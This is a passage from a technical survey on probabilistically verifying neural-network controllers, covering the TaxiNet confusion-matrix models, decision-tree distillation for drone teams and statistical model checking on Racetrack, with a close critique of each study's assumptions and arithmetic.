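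Encoding the network can still be useful for finding short failures. Six of the 27 policies were unsafe, and on three of them nuXmv found a failure a reported 10 to 100 times faster than the specialised program. All six failures were at most four steps long, so nuXmv needed only a few copies of the network to find them.

In Blocksworld and Puzzle, the cost counters cause much of the difficulty. Six blocks can be stacked in 4,051 ways and eight blocks in 394,353, but each counter multiplies these numbers by the number of values it can take. If a network ignores the counters, and they affect neither the moves nor the definition of an unsafe state, an engineer can delete them without changing the failure probability. COOL-MC has built chains of almost 3 million states, so it could probably list the remaining states. Predicate abstraction can achieve the same reduction automatically by never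 adding a condition about the counters.

Deleting the counters would not work for the cost-aware networks, because these networks use the counters to choose actions. The new program finished on only 5 of those 13 instances. Only 2 of the 5 had an upper bound below 1, and both had four blocks.

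## TaxiNet: replacing a camera and its network with measured error rates

Almost every network so far received the state directly, as a short list of numbers such as altitude and speed. TaxiNet, the network in Boeing's experimental taxiing system, instead receives a colour camera image of 360 × 200 pixels, or 216,000 brightness values. With 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has about 520,000 digits. Even if each input range were split only once, into two halves, the number of resulting cells would have about 65,000 digits.

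Hardly any of these images show a taxiway, so verification also requires a description of which ones the camera can produce from a given position. That depends on light, weather and skid marks, which no equation of motion describes. One approach keeps the network and replaces only the camera with a learned model that generates images. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests such models on taxiing and emergency braking. The proof then covers generated images, so its relevance to the real system depends on how closely they match real ones. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces both the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates.

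### A table of mistakes

TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple controller uses the two estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline, and therefore off the taxiway, or if its heading is more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction.

Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the distance into five cells, each 3.2 metres wide: far left, left, centre, right and far right. They divide the heading into three: left, straight and right. This gives 15 combinations, plus the failures. They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images from Boeing and counted how often it reported each cell for each true cell. Such a table of counts is a confusion matrix. For the heading it looks like this, with each count divided by its row total in brackets:

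| True heading | Images | Estimate: straight | Estimate: left | Estimate: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 4,748 (0.675) | 2,139 (0.304) | 148 (0.021) |
| Left | 2,101 | 91 (0.043) | 2,010 (0.957) | 0 |
| Right | 1,972 | 744 (0.377) | 211 (0.107) | 1,017 (0.516) |

Write α(s, e) for the probability of estimate e in true state s, g(e) for the controller's action and f(s, a) for the state that follows action a. The chain moves from s to s′ with probability

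P(s, s′) = Σ α(s, e) · [f(s, g(e)) = s′]

where the sum runs over all estimates e, and the bracket is again 1 if true and 0 if false. The controller itself never randomises, but the random estimates make the whole arrangement behave like the randomising policies that COOL-MC handles. The size of the model depends on the number of cells and not on the network, so a network a thousand times larger would give a chain of the same size.

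### From one row to the edge of the taxiway

The bottom row of the table has a large effect on safety. Suppose the aircraft is far right and pointing right, so that it leaves the taxiway if it goes straight on. Of the 629 images taken from the far right, TaxiNet placed 151 on the centreline (0.24) and the other 478 somewhere to the right (0.76). The controller goes straight on after either of two combinations of estimates:

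- "Centre" and "straight", with probability 0.24 × 0.377 = 0.090. The aircraft seems to be exactly where it should be.
- "Right" or "far right" together with "left", with probability 0.76 × 0.107 = 0.081. The aircraft seems to be on its way back to the centre.

The aircraft therefore leaves the taxiway on the next move with probability 0.172. Starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, it needs at least three moves to get that far:

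| True state | Bad move | Probability | Probability with the guard described below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | turns right | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| Right, pointing right | goes straight on | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| Far right, pointing right | goes straight on | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| All three in a row | | 0.0091 | 0.0039 |

The corresponding route to the left adds only 0.00006, because TaxiNet recognises a left heading 96% of the time. If it recognised a right heading every time, the route to the right would disappear and the total would drop from 0.0091 to 0.00006.

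Păsăreanu and colleagues publish their results as curves, but anyone can solve the printed model to get numbers. PRISM takes less than a tenth of a second to compute a probability of about 0.21 that the aircraft leaves the taxiway within 29 moves, the longest horizon for which they report a running time. A run ends if the aircraft turns too far, and it does not count as leaving the taxiway, although many of these aircraft would presumably have left it soon afterwards.

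Păsăreanu and colleagues consider a short horizon sufficient because a separate planner sets waypoints and the controller only steers from one to the next. But a route has many waypoints. If each stretch starts on the centreline and has a failure probability of 0.21, an aircraft fails within three stretches with probability 1 − 0.79³ = 0.51. Boeing was more interested in the trends than in the exact numbers at this early stage, and began retraining the network based on the confusion matrices.

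### Rejecting doubtful images

A run-time guard rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues extracted rules for such a guard from the network's neurons, using a separate set of 5,554 images. One rule, consisting of eight conditions on neuron values, applied to 755 of those images, and the network's estimate was off by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees on every one.

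On the main dataset, the guard rejected 1,983 images, or 17.9%. Among the remaining 9,125, 66% of position estimates and 76% of heading estimates were correct, compared with 62% and 70% without the guard. These modest gains compound because a failure takes several mistakes in a row. The probability of leaving the taxiway falls from 0.0091 to 0.0040 over three moves and from about 0.21 to 0.14 over 29. The probability of turning too far falls from 0.017 to 0.008 over three moves.

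If the guard rejects an image, the system takes another, and after ten rejections in a row it hands over to a fail-safe such as the pilot. In the model, each new image is an independent draw, so the probability of ten rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if the guard rejected the first image because of a shadow on the taxiway, the shadow will still be there a fraction of a second later. In the extreme case, where whatever causes the first rejection also causes the other nine, the system hands over with probability 0.179.

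### How far off the counts may be

Even with representative images, the measured rates differ from the true ones by chance. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a program called FACT to turn the counts into confidence intervals for the failure probability over the three-move horizon, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. All the intervals lie below 0.04 for leaving the taxiway and below 0.06 for turning too far, and they are narrower with the guard. The upper end of an interval may be several times the estimate. FACT could not handle a longer horizon within two hours because it first derives a single algebraic formula for the failure probability in terms of all the unknown rates.

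They also left out every mistake that never occurred in the data. For instance, TaxiNet never placed an aircraft on the left when it was far right, but after 629 images without that mistake, the mistake's true rate could still be as high as 0.5% at 95% confidence. In the one case they could compare, including the unseen mistakes hardly changed the interval but raised the running time from 6 to 141 seconds.

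### Mistakes that come together

Like the pilot model for VerticalCAS, the chain treats successive mistakes as independent, but a camera's mistakes often have a lasting cause such as low sun or a wet surface. Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway only if the network makes the same mistake three times in a row, and it makes this mistake in 20% of all images. The independent model gives

0.2³ = 0.008

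Now suppose the rate is 2% on half of all days and 38% on the other half. The average is still 20%, so the confusion matrix is the same, but the real failure probability is

½ × 0.02³ + ½ × 0.38³ = 0.027

which is more than three times as high. Collecting more images does not help, because the table contains only the average.

Mistakes about position and heading can also occur together. Păsăreanu and colleagues keep the model simple by using a separate table for each and multiplying the probabilities. For an aircraft that is far right and pointing right, this gave a total of 0.172 for the two combinations of estimates. If every image misplaced on the centreline also showed a heading misread as straight, the first combination would have probability 0.24 instead of 0.090. The second could be as high as 0.107, so the total could reach 0.347. With the opposite pattern, the total could be 0. A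 joint table would record how often the mistakes occur together, but it has 225 entries instead of 34, so there would be fewer images for each. It would also record heading errors separately for each position. The current heading table pools all positions, so the chain applies heading errors measured mostly near the centre to an aircraft at the edge.

Păsăreanu and colleagues explicitly assume that the images are independent draws from a fixed distribution and that the real system will face the same distribution. They call the result an "average-case" analysis. In the slides for a later talk, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu responds to the concern that the data may be unrepresentative by saying that the system should be safe at least in this average case.

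The slides also describe a worst-case alternative, which assumes the estimates can be arbitrarily wrong and works out which ones keep the aircraft safe. In a version with three position cells, an aircraft that is right of centre and pointing right stays safe under three of the nine possible estimates: the correct one, "centre, pointing right" and "right, pointing straight". All three make the controller turn left. A monitor can then stop the aircraft when the sequence of estimates breaks the derived rules. This approach needs no error rates, but it may stop an aircraft that was in no danger.

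### Splitting a run by lighting

Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, sorted the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones. The network estimates the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones. They gave each condition its own confusion matrix and defined a scenario as 20 steps in one condition. These are the worst-case failure probabilities over two scenarios, if the aircraft starts centred and straight with a probability of at least 0.9:

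| First 20 steps | Next 20 steps | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled table | Pooled table | 0.307 |

The pooled table gives a failure probability ten times too high for a bright run and just over half the right value for a dark one. On average, it is not far off. The overall heading accuracy of 70% suggests that about 43% of the images are bright, and runs mixed in that proportion would fail with probability 0.33. Correlation matters less for this average than in the three-mistake example because many dark runs fail anyway over 40 steps. But an operator who wants to taxi at night needs the figure for dark runs.

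To join scenarios, Watson and colleagues summarise each one by a matrix A and a vector b. A gives the probability of ending in each safe state from each starting state, and b gives the probability of failing along the way. One scenario followed by another has the summary

(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

so a failure happens either in the first scenario or after surviving it. In their small example, an aircraft in state 1 fails with probability 0.2, stays in state 1 with 0.6 and moves to state 2 with 0.2. From state 2 the failure probability is 0.1. After two scenarios, the failure probability from state 1 is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. The program computes each summary once, which took 80 seconds for the two TaxiNet scenarios together. Running PRISM on a single sequence of 64 bright scenarios took 482 seconds.

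If nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, a further rule gives an upper bound. It needs a condition on the aircraft's likely whereabouts that holds at the start and still holds after any scenario the aircraft survives. If each scenario then fails with a probability of at most ε, a sequence of k scenarios fails with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

Watson and colleagues found such a condition for TaxiNet with ε = 0.306 when the scenarios can be any mixture of bright and dark. The bound is then 0.52 for two scenarios and 0.84 for five, which would hardly support a safety case. If all the scenarios are bright, ε can be 0.01, and the bound for ten scenarios is 0.096.

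They obtained similar results for a simulated race car that uses a laser scanner. The car fails with probability 0.338 on four left turns in a row and 0.069 on four right turns, so the designer at least knows to start with left turns. They advise taking the exact numbers "with a grain of salt".

The split removes only the correlation that comes from the chosen conditions. Within a dark scenario, the model still draws each estimate independently, so it still can't represent a puddle that causes errors for ten steps in a row. Someone also has to identify the relevant conditions and collect labelled images for each.

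### Differences inside a cell

Even under constant light, the error rate can vary within a cell. Suppose that in the far-right cell, the share of images that TaxiNet places on the centreline rises evenly from 10% at 4.8 metres to 38% at 8 metres. The average is 24%, as in the table, but the rate for an aircraft about to leave the taxiway is 38%. More images would only narrow the confidence interval around 24%.

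Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this objection to the TaxiNet study in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. Their method uses logistic regression to estimate how the error rate changes within each cell, and widens the probability intervals accordingly. They prove that the resulting interval MDP covers the real system with high probability. They tested the method on automatic braking, where the network either detects an obstacle or misses it. In their experiments the bounds held, while simpler models were sometimes too optimistic.

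The motion of the aircraft has the same problem. In the TaxiNet model, a right turn from the centre cell always leads to the cell on the right. A real aircraft could start that turn 1.5 metres to the left or right of the centreline, and the two starting points might lead to different cells. The model is therefore a midpoint model, like the first model of the road to the wall. Its failure probability would not be an upper bound even if every entry in the confusion matrices were exact.

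### A probability about a probability

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, set out to prove a bound that takes both problems of data and of motion into account. They replace each measured error rate with a confidence interval. For the motion, an adversary chooses among the cells that may come next, as on the road to the wall. The result is an interval MDP, and PRISM computes the lowest probability of success, written 1 − β. The guarantee has two layers:

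Pr over datasets [ Pr over runs (the run is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The inner probability is the chance that a run of the system succeeds. If 1 − β is 0.69, at least 69% of runs should succeed in the long run. This bound may be false if an unlucky sample produces intervals that miss the true error rates. The outer probability accounts for that risk. With α = 0.05, at most one dataset in 20 should give a false bound. The figure of 0.95 therefore describes how often the procedure works, not the probability that the system is safe.

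The two numbers pull against each other. A smaller α needs wider intervals, which give the adversary more freedom and lower 1 − β.

The first test system is a simulated agent that has to reach a waypoint without hitting a barrier. Peper and colleagues divided its area into 576 tiles and collected 200 noisy estimates of the waypoint's position for each. With α = 0.05, the lower bound on the probability of success was 0.69 from the far corner and 0.84 from the closest of the ten starting points. In simulation, practically every run succeeded. The bound also depends on tile size. In a separate comparison, it rose from 0.036 with tiles of width 1 to 0.9998 with tiles of width 0.5. The main experiment also used width 0.5, but its bounds were lower.

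The second system, a car that must build up speed to climb a hill, estimates its position from noisy images. The guaranteed probability of reaching the top within 200 steps was 0.9991, but this was for starting points where the car was already close to the top and moving at or near its maximum speed, so it needed only about four steps to get there.

The algorithms also fall short of the theorem in some places:

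- **Confidence:** The theorem needs the intervals for all states to be correct at once. The algorithm divides α among the possible estimates within one state, but not among the 576 states. If the intervals of each state were correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, all of them would be correct with probability 0.99⁵⁷⁶, or about 0.003. Dividing α by the number of states as well would fix this, at the price of wider intervals and a lower 1 − β.
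- **Unseen estimates:** The algorithm computes intervals only for estimates that appear in the data. An estimate that is missing from 200 samples may still have a probability of up to 1.5%.
- **Corners:** To find where a cell can lead, the program runs the controller only at the cell's corners. The hill car's controller is a neural network, so the program would also need to check the whole cell, as in the VerticalCAS analysis.

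In simulation, the model covered every observed run, which is good evidence that these gaps did little harm here. It is not a proof.

### Checking the table somewhere else

The guarantee applies to the environment that supplied the data. For a new environment, Peper and colleagues collect new data and estimate the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. For each state, they start with a uniform prior, which treats all possible error rates as equally likely, update it with the new counts, and draw many sets of rates from the updated distribution. The share of these sets that falls inside the intervals is the confidence for that state, written 1 − γ.

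Suppose the old interval for some mistake runs from 0.09 to 0.12, and the network makes this mistake in 30 of 200 new images. The updated distribution is centred near 0.15, and less than 10% of it lies inside the interval, so the old guarantee probably does not carry over.

To get one number for the whole system, Peper and colleagues take the median over all states. The median was between 0.65 and 0.78 in four tests without a change of environment, and 0 in ten environments with a strong bias in the estimates, where 2.5% to 50.5% of runs succeeded. It separates the two groups perfectly, but they left out all the weaker biases because they could not say for certain which group those belonged to. Such borderline environments are probably the more common problem in practice.

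The median also does not support the guarantee for the new environment. The theorem requires all the error rates to lie within their intervals at once, but the median can be high even if almost half of the states have rates outside theirs, and the system may fail in those states. Peper and colleagues mention the minimum over all states as a more cautious choice, but found it too sensitive to states with few data points.

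Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use such intervals while the system is running. Their shield tracks where the aircraft might be, given all the estimates so far, and allows an action only if it is acceptable with a high enough probability under every set of error rates in the intervals. They point out that the table remains usable with a new controller, because the controller changes how often the aircraft visits each state but not the error rates within a state. New lighting can make the table inaccurate because it changes those rates.

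Their method lets the rates vary from step to step within the intervals. This covers some correlated mistakes, but intervals based on pooled data are too narrow to cover a change in lighting. With 11,108 images, a 95% interval around TaxiNet's overall heading accuracy runs from about 0.69 to 0.71, which excludes the accuracy on both bright images (0.91) and dark ones (0.54).

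## Multi-agent communication: checking a decision tree in place of the network

The TaxiNet models replaced a network with a table of its measured mistakes. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, can also replace a network. The tree for the vehicle driving towards the wall needs only one question, whether d is below 2.6. The vehicle stops if it is and advances otherwise. An engineer can train a tree to imitate a network, which is called distillation, and give the tree to the model checker.

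Trees are much easier to check than networks. Each test in a tree usually compares one variable with a fixed number, so each leaf, or end point, covers a box of states with a single action. These boxes can be read directly from the tree, whereas MOSAIC has to search for them. But a proof about the tree applies to the network only if the two behave alike.

### A tree that plays Pong

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a distillation program called VIPER. It works in rounds:

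1. Let the current policy play and record the states it visits. In the first round this is the network, and later it is the latest tree.
2. Run the network on those states to find out what it would have done.
3. Train a new tree on all the data so far, with more weight on states where a mistake is costly.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the tree that performs best.

The weight of a state s is

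V(s) − min over actions a of Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the future reward if the network makes every choice, and Q(s, a) is the future reward if the player takes action a first and the network makes every later choice. In Pong, the weight is small while the ball is far away and large just before it lands. A tree needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on Atari Pong with these weights, and 7,967 with an older method that treats all mistakes alike.

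The proof is for a simpler, one-player version of Pong. The ball bounces off the top and sides of the screen, and the paddle has to catch it at the bottom. The network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in test runs. Bastani and colleagues then used the SMT solver Z3 to search for a ball in the upper half of the screen that the paddle would miss on the way down. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so a trip down and back takes at most 40 steps. If the paddle catches the ball on every such trip, it never loses.

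Z3 found that the tree can lose if the ball starts close to one side of the screen, because the paddle then swings back and forth and sometimes misses the ball. Bastani and colleagues repaired this in two ways, either by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in this situation or by making the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

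This proof does not cover the network. The network did not have the fault that Z3 found in the tree, but Bastani and colleagues say they cannot know whether it has other faults.

### Drones that send messages

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026) uses decision trees to draw conclusions about the original networks. Its simulated drones work in teams of three, five or seven and have up to 200 steps to capture three fixed targets on a 20 × 20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one square. It can see targets only within two squares, but it can send one of 128 messages to all drones within eight squares. The messages have no preassigned meanings, and the networks learn how to use them during training. Each network combines the messages it receives using attention weights, which determine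 how much each message counts.

Farooq and Iqbal trained one tree per drone on 100,000 recorded decisions. Trees that used only the 14 numbers in a drone's observation agreed with the networks on 78.2% of decisions. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, agreement rose to 97.9% for teams of five. Each of these trees has about 1,800 questions.

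A program then translates each tree into a PRISM module, a component with its own variables. The variables are integers, so the program replaces the test "distance at most 3.5" with "squared distance at most 12", which is equivalent on a grid.

Attention weights are fractions that the network computes, so the program replaces them with a table that gives one of four levels for each combination of 20 distances and 128 messages. These levels match the network's in 96.2% of test cases. Farooq and Iqbal multiply the 3.8% error by the share of questions that involve attention, which is under 3%, and conclude that the effect on actions is about 0.1%. This calculation is unreliable because a question near the top of a tree affects many more decisions than one near the bottom. The same properties passed with two, four and eight levels, which is a better reason not to worry about the error.

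The model also adds random actions. If the network moved left in 94% of the test decisions at some leaf, the drone in the model moves left there with probability 0.94 and takes each of the other four actions with probability 0.015. (The average over all leaves is also 0.94.) Adding these random actions does not make the model cautious. If the network's other 6% were all moves to the right, towards another drone, the model would understate the probability of that move by a factor of four.

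The trees replace only the choice of movement. The system builds on an earlier one, described in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), in which a separate encoder network picks the messages using the drone's observation and a hidden state that serves as memory. The verification study describes no tree or table for an encoder, so it is unclear how the PRISM model determines which message a drone sends next.

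The policies in the verification study were also trained with memory, so the same observation can lead to different actions after different histories. COOL-MC therefore can't be applied directly, because it requires each action to depend only on the current state. Marzari and colleagues list teams of networks with memory among the field's open problems.

### Two drones at a time

Because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of drones, Farooq and Iqbal check collisions one pair at a time and add up the results:

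P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide)

where the sum runs over all pairs, 10 for five drones and 21 for seven. This inequality always holds, but each pair's probability also depends on what the other drones do. The model replaces those drones with random processes, whose probabilities come from 1,000 further simulation runs.

| Drones | States | Total time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 142,000 | 18 min | 0.8 GB |
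| 5 | 1.28 million | 52 min | 3.2 GB |
| 7 | 9.87 million | 3 h 46 min | 12.4 GB |

Farooq and Iqbal report about 160,000 states for each two-drone model, but the drones' starting squares alone give 400 × 400 = 160,000 combinations. The step counter, the messages and the captured targets, which they also list as state variables, should add more states. The model that PRISM solved may therefore be simpler than the one they describe.

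For five drones, 16 of the 18 properties met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. Farooq and Iqbal also simulated 10,000 runs with the original networks and compared six of the properties:

| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone violates the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| The drones always keep their minimum distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
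| The team captures at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| The team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Drones coordinate a capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The other failed property requires the drones to take on different roles. For the three safety properties in the table, the model and the simulation differ by at most 0.6 percentage points (0.5 elsewhere in the study). The other two safety properties, about deadlock and staying in contact, have no published comparison.

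The starting positions cannot be quite as described either. If five drones start in random squares, no two in the same one, at least two will be in touching squares about one time in six. That is too close if the minimum distance is two squares, Farooq and Iqbal's example value. But the reported probability of ever getting too close is only 2.8%, so the drones probably start further apart.

Adding up the results for each pair of drones works well for small teams. For three drones, the sum is 0.12%, and a direct check of the whole team gives 0.10%. For seven, the sum is 0.41%, and simulation gives 0.38%. Ten drones form 45 pairs, and at 0.03% each the sum would be 1.35%, which is over the 1% limit even if the team is safe. Farooq and Iqbal suggest checking groups of nearby drones together and then combining the groups.

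Their worst-case error calculation is wrong. They allow an error of 0.08 percentage points per pair, or 1.68 points over 21 pairs, and say the total stays well below 1%, but it would be about 2.1%. The 0.08 seems to be the change in the total when they halved the calibration data. If so, the real error may be much smaller, but they have no worst-case figure for it.

### How much 97.9% agreement proves

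A disagreement rate of 2.1% per decision adds up quickly. If disagreements are independent, the probability of at least one in 50 decisions is

1 − 0.979⁵⁰ = 0.65

A team of five makes 50 decisions in ten steps. In a full run of 200 steps it makes 1,000, and we should expect about 21 disagreements.

Most disagreements between the tree and the network are probably harmless. A drone that goes up and then left reaches the same square as one that goes left and then up. But a disagreement can take the drone into a situation that the network would have avoided, where the tree has had little training. VIPER reduces this problem by collecting data while the tree is in control. Farooq and Iqbal describe only a single round of training on recorded runs.

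They do prove a general bound. A tree and a network that start in the same state and meet the same chance events stay together until their first disagreement. The network's failure probability can therefore exceed the tree's by at most the probability that they ever disagree:

p(network) ≤ p(tree) + H · ε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the disagreement rate. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the right-hand side is about 4.2. Farooq and Iqbal call the bound vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. For a team, H should count every drone's decisions. If five drones collide in 0.3% of runs under the trees, ε would have to be below 7 in a million to show that they collide in less than 1% of runs under the networks.

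Average agreement also doesn't show where the disagreements occur. Farooq and Iqbal report that only 7% of them happen when another drone is within two squares, and they use this to explain why the safety results match so well. But they do not say how often drones are that close. Disagreements at close range make up 0.021 × 0.07, or about 0.15%, of all decisions. With the same 97.9% overall agreement, the tree would disagree with the network in 1.5% of close-range decisions if those were 10% of all decisions, but in 15% if they were only 1%.

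In an extreme example from Bastani and colleagues, a corridor has a large reward down a side turning near its left end and a slightly smaller one at its right end. The best policy goes left and takes the turning. A policy that always goes left agrees with it everywhere except at the turning but gets no reward, while one that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere but gets nearly the full reward. This is why VIPER weights states by how much reward a wrong action there could lose.

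The simulation is much better evidence about the networks than the agreement rate. It estimates their collision probability at 0.2% ± 0.09 percentage points, which is enough to show that the probability is below 1% for the simulated starting positions. This conclusion does not depend on the tree. If the simulation is the reason for trusting the tree's result, that result cannot be more certain than the simulation.

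### Turning the estimate into a bound

Farooq and Iqbal say they verify a "probabilistic abstraction" rather than the networks directly, and they do not claim that their numbers are provably conservative. They name three sources of error (the distillation, the random actions at the leaves and the estimated behaviour of the other drones) and propose two improvements.

The first is to replace the estimated probabilities with 99% confidence intervals and let PRISM find the worst case, as in the interval models for TaxiNet. They expect intervals 0.03 to 0.05 wide, which would raise the collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%. Those widths look optimistic, because the typical situation in their calibration data has only 87 samples. Even an action that never occurred in 87 samples could have a probability of almost 0.06, and the interval for an action that occurred half the time would be more than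 0.25 wide.

Even correct intervals would cover only the average behaviour in each situation, as the error rates for TaxiNet's cells do. A sound model would have to allow every action the network can choose in any state that belongs to the situation.

The second proposal is to use contracts between drones. For example, a drone might have to send an "avoid" message with probability at least 0.9 whenever another drone is within three squares. The engineer would then analyse each drone assuming that the others keep their contracts. This could give tighter results for large teams, but someone would still have to prove that the networks keep the contracts.

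### Letting the tree fly the drone

If the tree controls the drone, its disagreement rate with the network no longer matters, because the drone uses the verified policy. The random actions at the leaves can also be removed, which lowers the computed collision probability from 0.3% to 0.25%. To match the model more closely, the drones would also have to use the attention table instead of the real weights, and a tree or table would have to replace any network that picks the messages. The model of the other drones would still be an estimate, and it would need new data from teams that fly with trees.

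A tree may perform worse than the network it replaces. In the drone study, the tree model captured all three targets in 43.8% of runs, against 48.2% for the networks. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) reports a much larger gap on a lunar landing task: a network scored 241, a tree distilled from one scored −150, and a tree trained directly, without a network to imitate, scored −57. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) found that trees with up to 1,024 leaves matched their networks on most tasks and beat them on lunar landing, but fell well short on two complex tasks, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that agents in small simulated worlds coordinated better when their trees were trained together instead of separately.

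A deployed tree still needs a safety proof that covers enough time steps. Bastani and colleagues also proved a cart-pole tree safe, but only for ten steps and with simplified equations of motion. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and they found failures in 20. One tree with a nearly perfect score was provably safe for the first ten steps, but it failed later from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

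König and colleagues use such failures to improve the tree. Their program traces each possible failure back to earlier states, trains the tree further from there and checks it again. On a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, 53 of 60 attempts produced a tree that provably reaches the top within 200 steps from every permitted start. On cart-pole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but most attempts ended because the verifier ran out of memory. Neither task includes random faults, so these proofs rule out failure within the horizon but do not compute probabilities.

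## Racetrack and stochastic control tasks: sampling and certificates in place of enumeration

Most of the difficulties so far come from the number of states, cells or histories that a program has to enumerate. Two methods can estimate or bound a failure probability without enumerating them. An engineer can run the controller many times and calculate how far the observed crash rate may be from the true one. They can also look for a certificate, which here means a function whose average behaviour proves that failures are unlikely.

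### Driving the same track thousands of times

Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking*, applied sampling to Racetrack, a driving game on squared paper. (Gros is not the Gross who developed COOL-MC.) The state is the vehicle's position and velocity, in whole numbers. At each step, a network with two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs picks one of nine accelerations. With probability 0.2 the road is slippery and the velocity stays the same. A run ends when the vehicle reaches the goal line or hits a wall.

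Statistical model checking simulates such runs and counts the crashes. The program keeps only the current state in memory and runs the network once per step. If the network picks an action the model does not allow, the program counts the run as stalled, whereas COOL-MC substitutes another action.

Suppose the true crash probability is q, and a fraction q′ of n independent runs ends in a crash. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a large error:

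P(|q′ − q| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

To keep this chance at or below δ, we need

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Gros and colleagues chose ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. The formula then gives 3.689 / 0.0002, or about 18,445 runs. The formula does not include the number of states, so the same number of runs is enough for a model with a thousand states or a trillion.

The formula covers the worst case, so most estimates need fewer runs. A common approximation for 95% confidence is 3.84 × q(1 − q) / ε², which gives about 9,600 runs if the vehicle crashes half the time but only 380 if it crashes 1% of the time. In the experiments, barely trained networks were quick to analyse because they nearly always crashed, and well-trained ones because they nearly always reached the goal. Half-trained networks took the longest.

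To test larger models, Gros and colleagues divided each square on one map into smaller ones. The largest version had almost 150 million states, but the number of drives needed per starting square hardly rose. The time per starting square grew roughly in line with the size of the map, because each drive took more steps. At COOL-MC's speed of about 3 milliseconds per state, evaluating a network on 150 million states would take about five days. In Gros and colleagues' experiments, each evaluation took 1 to 4 milliseconds, so 18,445 drives of 100 steps each would take half an hour to two hours.

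That time gives the answer for only one starting square, whereas value iteration computes the answers for all states together. Gros and colleagues wanted a map of the whole track, so they repeated the sampling for every square. Their scaling study took 158,377 hours of processing, or about 18 years on one machine, although the work is easy to divide among many machines.

The 95% confidence also applies to each square separately. On a map with 1,000 starting squares, as many as 50 estimates might be off by more than 0.01. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, we can replace δ with δ/1,000, which requires about 53,000 runs per square.

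### Failures that are too rare to count

An error of 0.01 is acceptable for a vehicle that crashes in half its runs, but it is too large for estimating failure rates near one in a million. With ε set to one in a million, Hoeffding's formula requires 1.8 trillion runs. The approximation for rare events requires fewer runs, but estimating such a rate to within 10% still takes about 384 million.

About 3 million runs without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million.

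Unlike simulation, a model checker can readily compute the probability of very rare events, provided that its numerical error is small enough. In the platelet study, Storm found a policy that runs out of stock with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simulating that policy would take about 3 billion runs, on average, to produce one shortage.

Sampling is also harder to use for queries with no horizon. Gros and colleagues stopped each run after 10,000 steps, and we cannot learn from simulation alone what would have happened in the runs that were still going.

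### Faults that the training score did not reveal

None of this mattered much for the Racetrack networks, because they failed often. On the smallest map, the best network crashed with probability below 0.1 from most squares. On the two larger maps, the crash probability was above 0.5 over large parts of the track.

Gros and colleagues then made the road more slippery than in training, so that accelerations failed half the time. An exhaustive model checker computed the best possible policy under these conditions. The network matched it only near the goal line, so the slippery road only partly explains the network's failures elsewhere. This comparison required enumeration, because sampling evaluates a given policy but does not find the best one.

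The maps also showed faults that the usual measure of training progress did not. Between 70,000 and 90,000 rounds of training, the average reward and the overall probability of reaching the goal both rose slightly, but in one area near the start of the track that probability fell below 0.25. Another network began every training run from the starting line of a ring-shaped track. It happened to find the goal by the lower route first and never learned to drive on the upper part.

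*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that this approach treats the network as a black box but still needs an executable formal model of the task. Sampling therefore removes the limit on the number of states, but the model may still not describe the real system accurately.

### Choices that the simulation has to make

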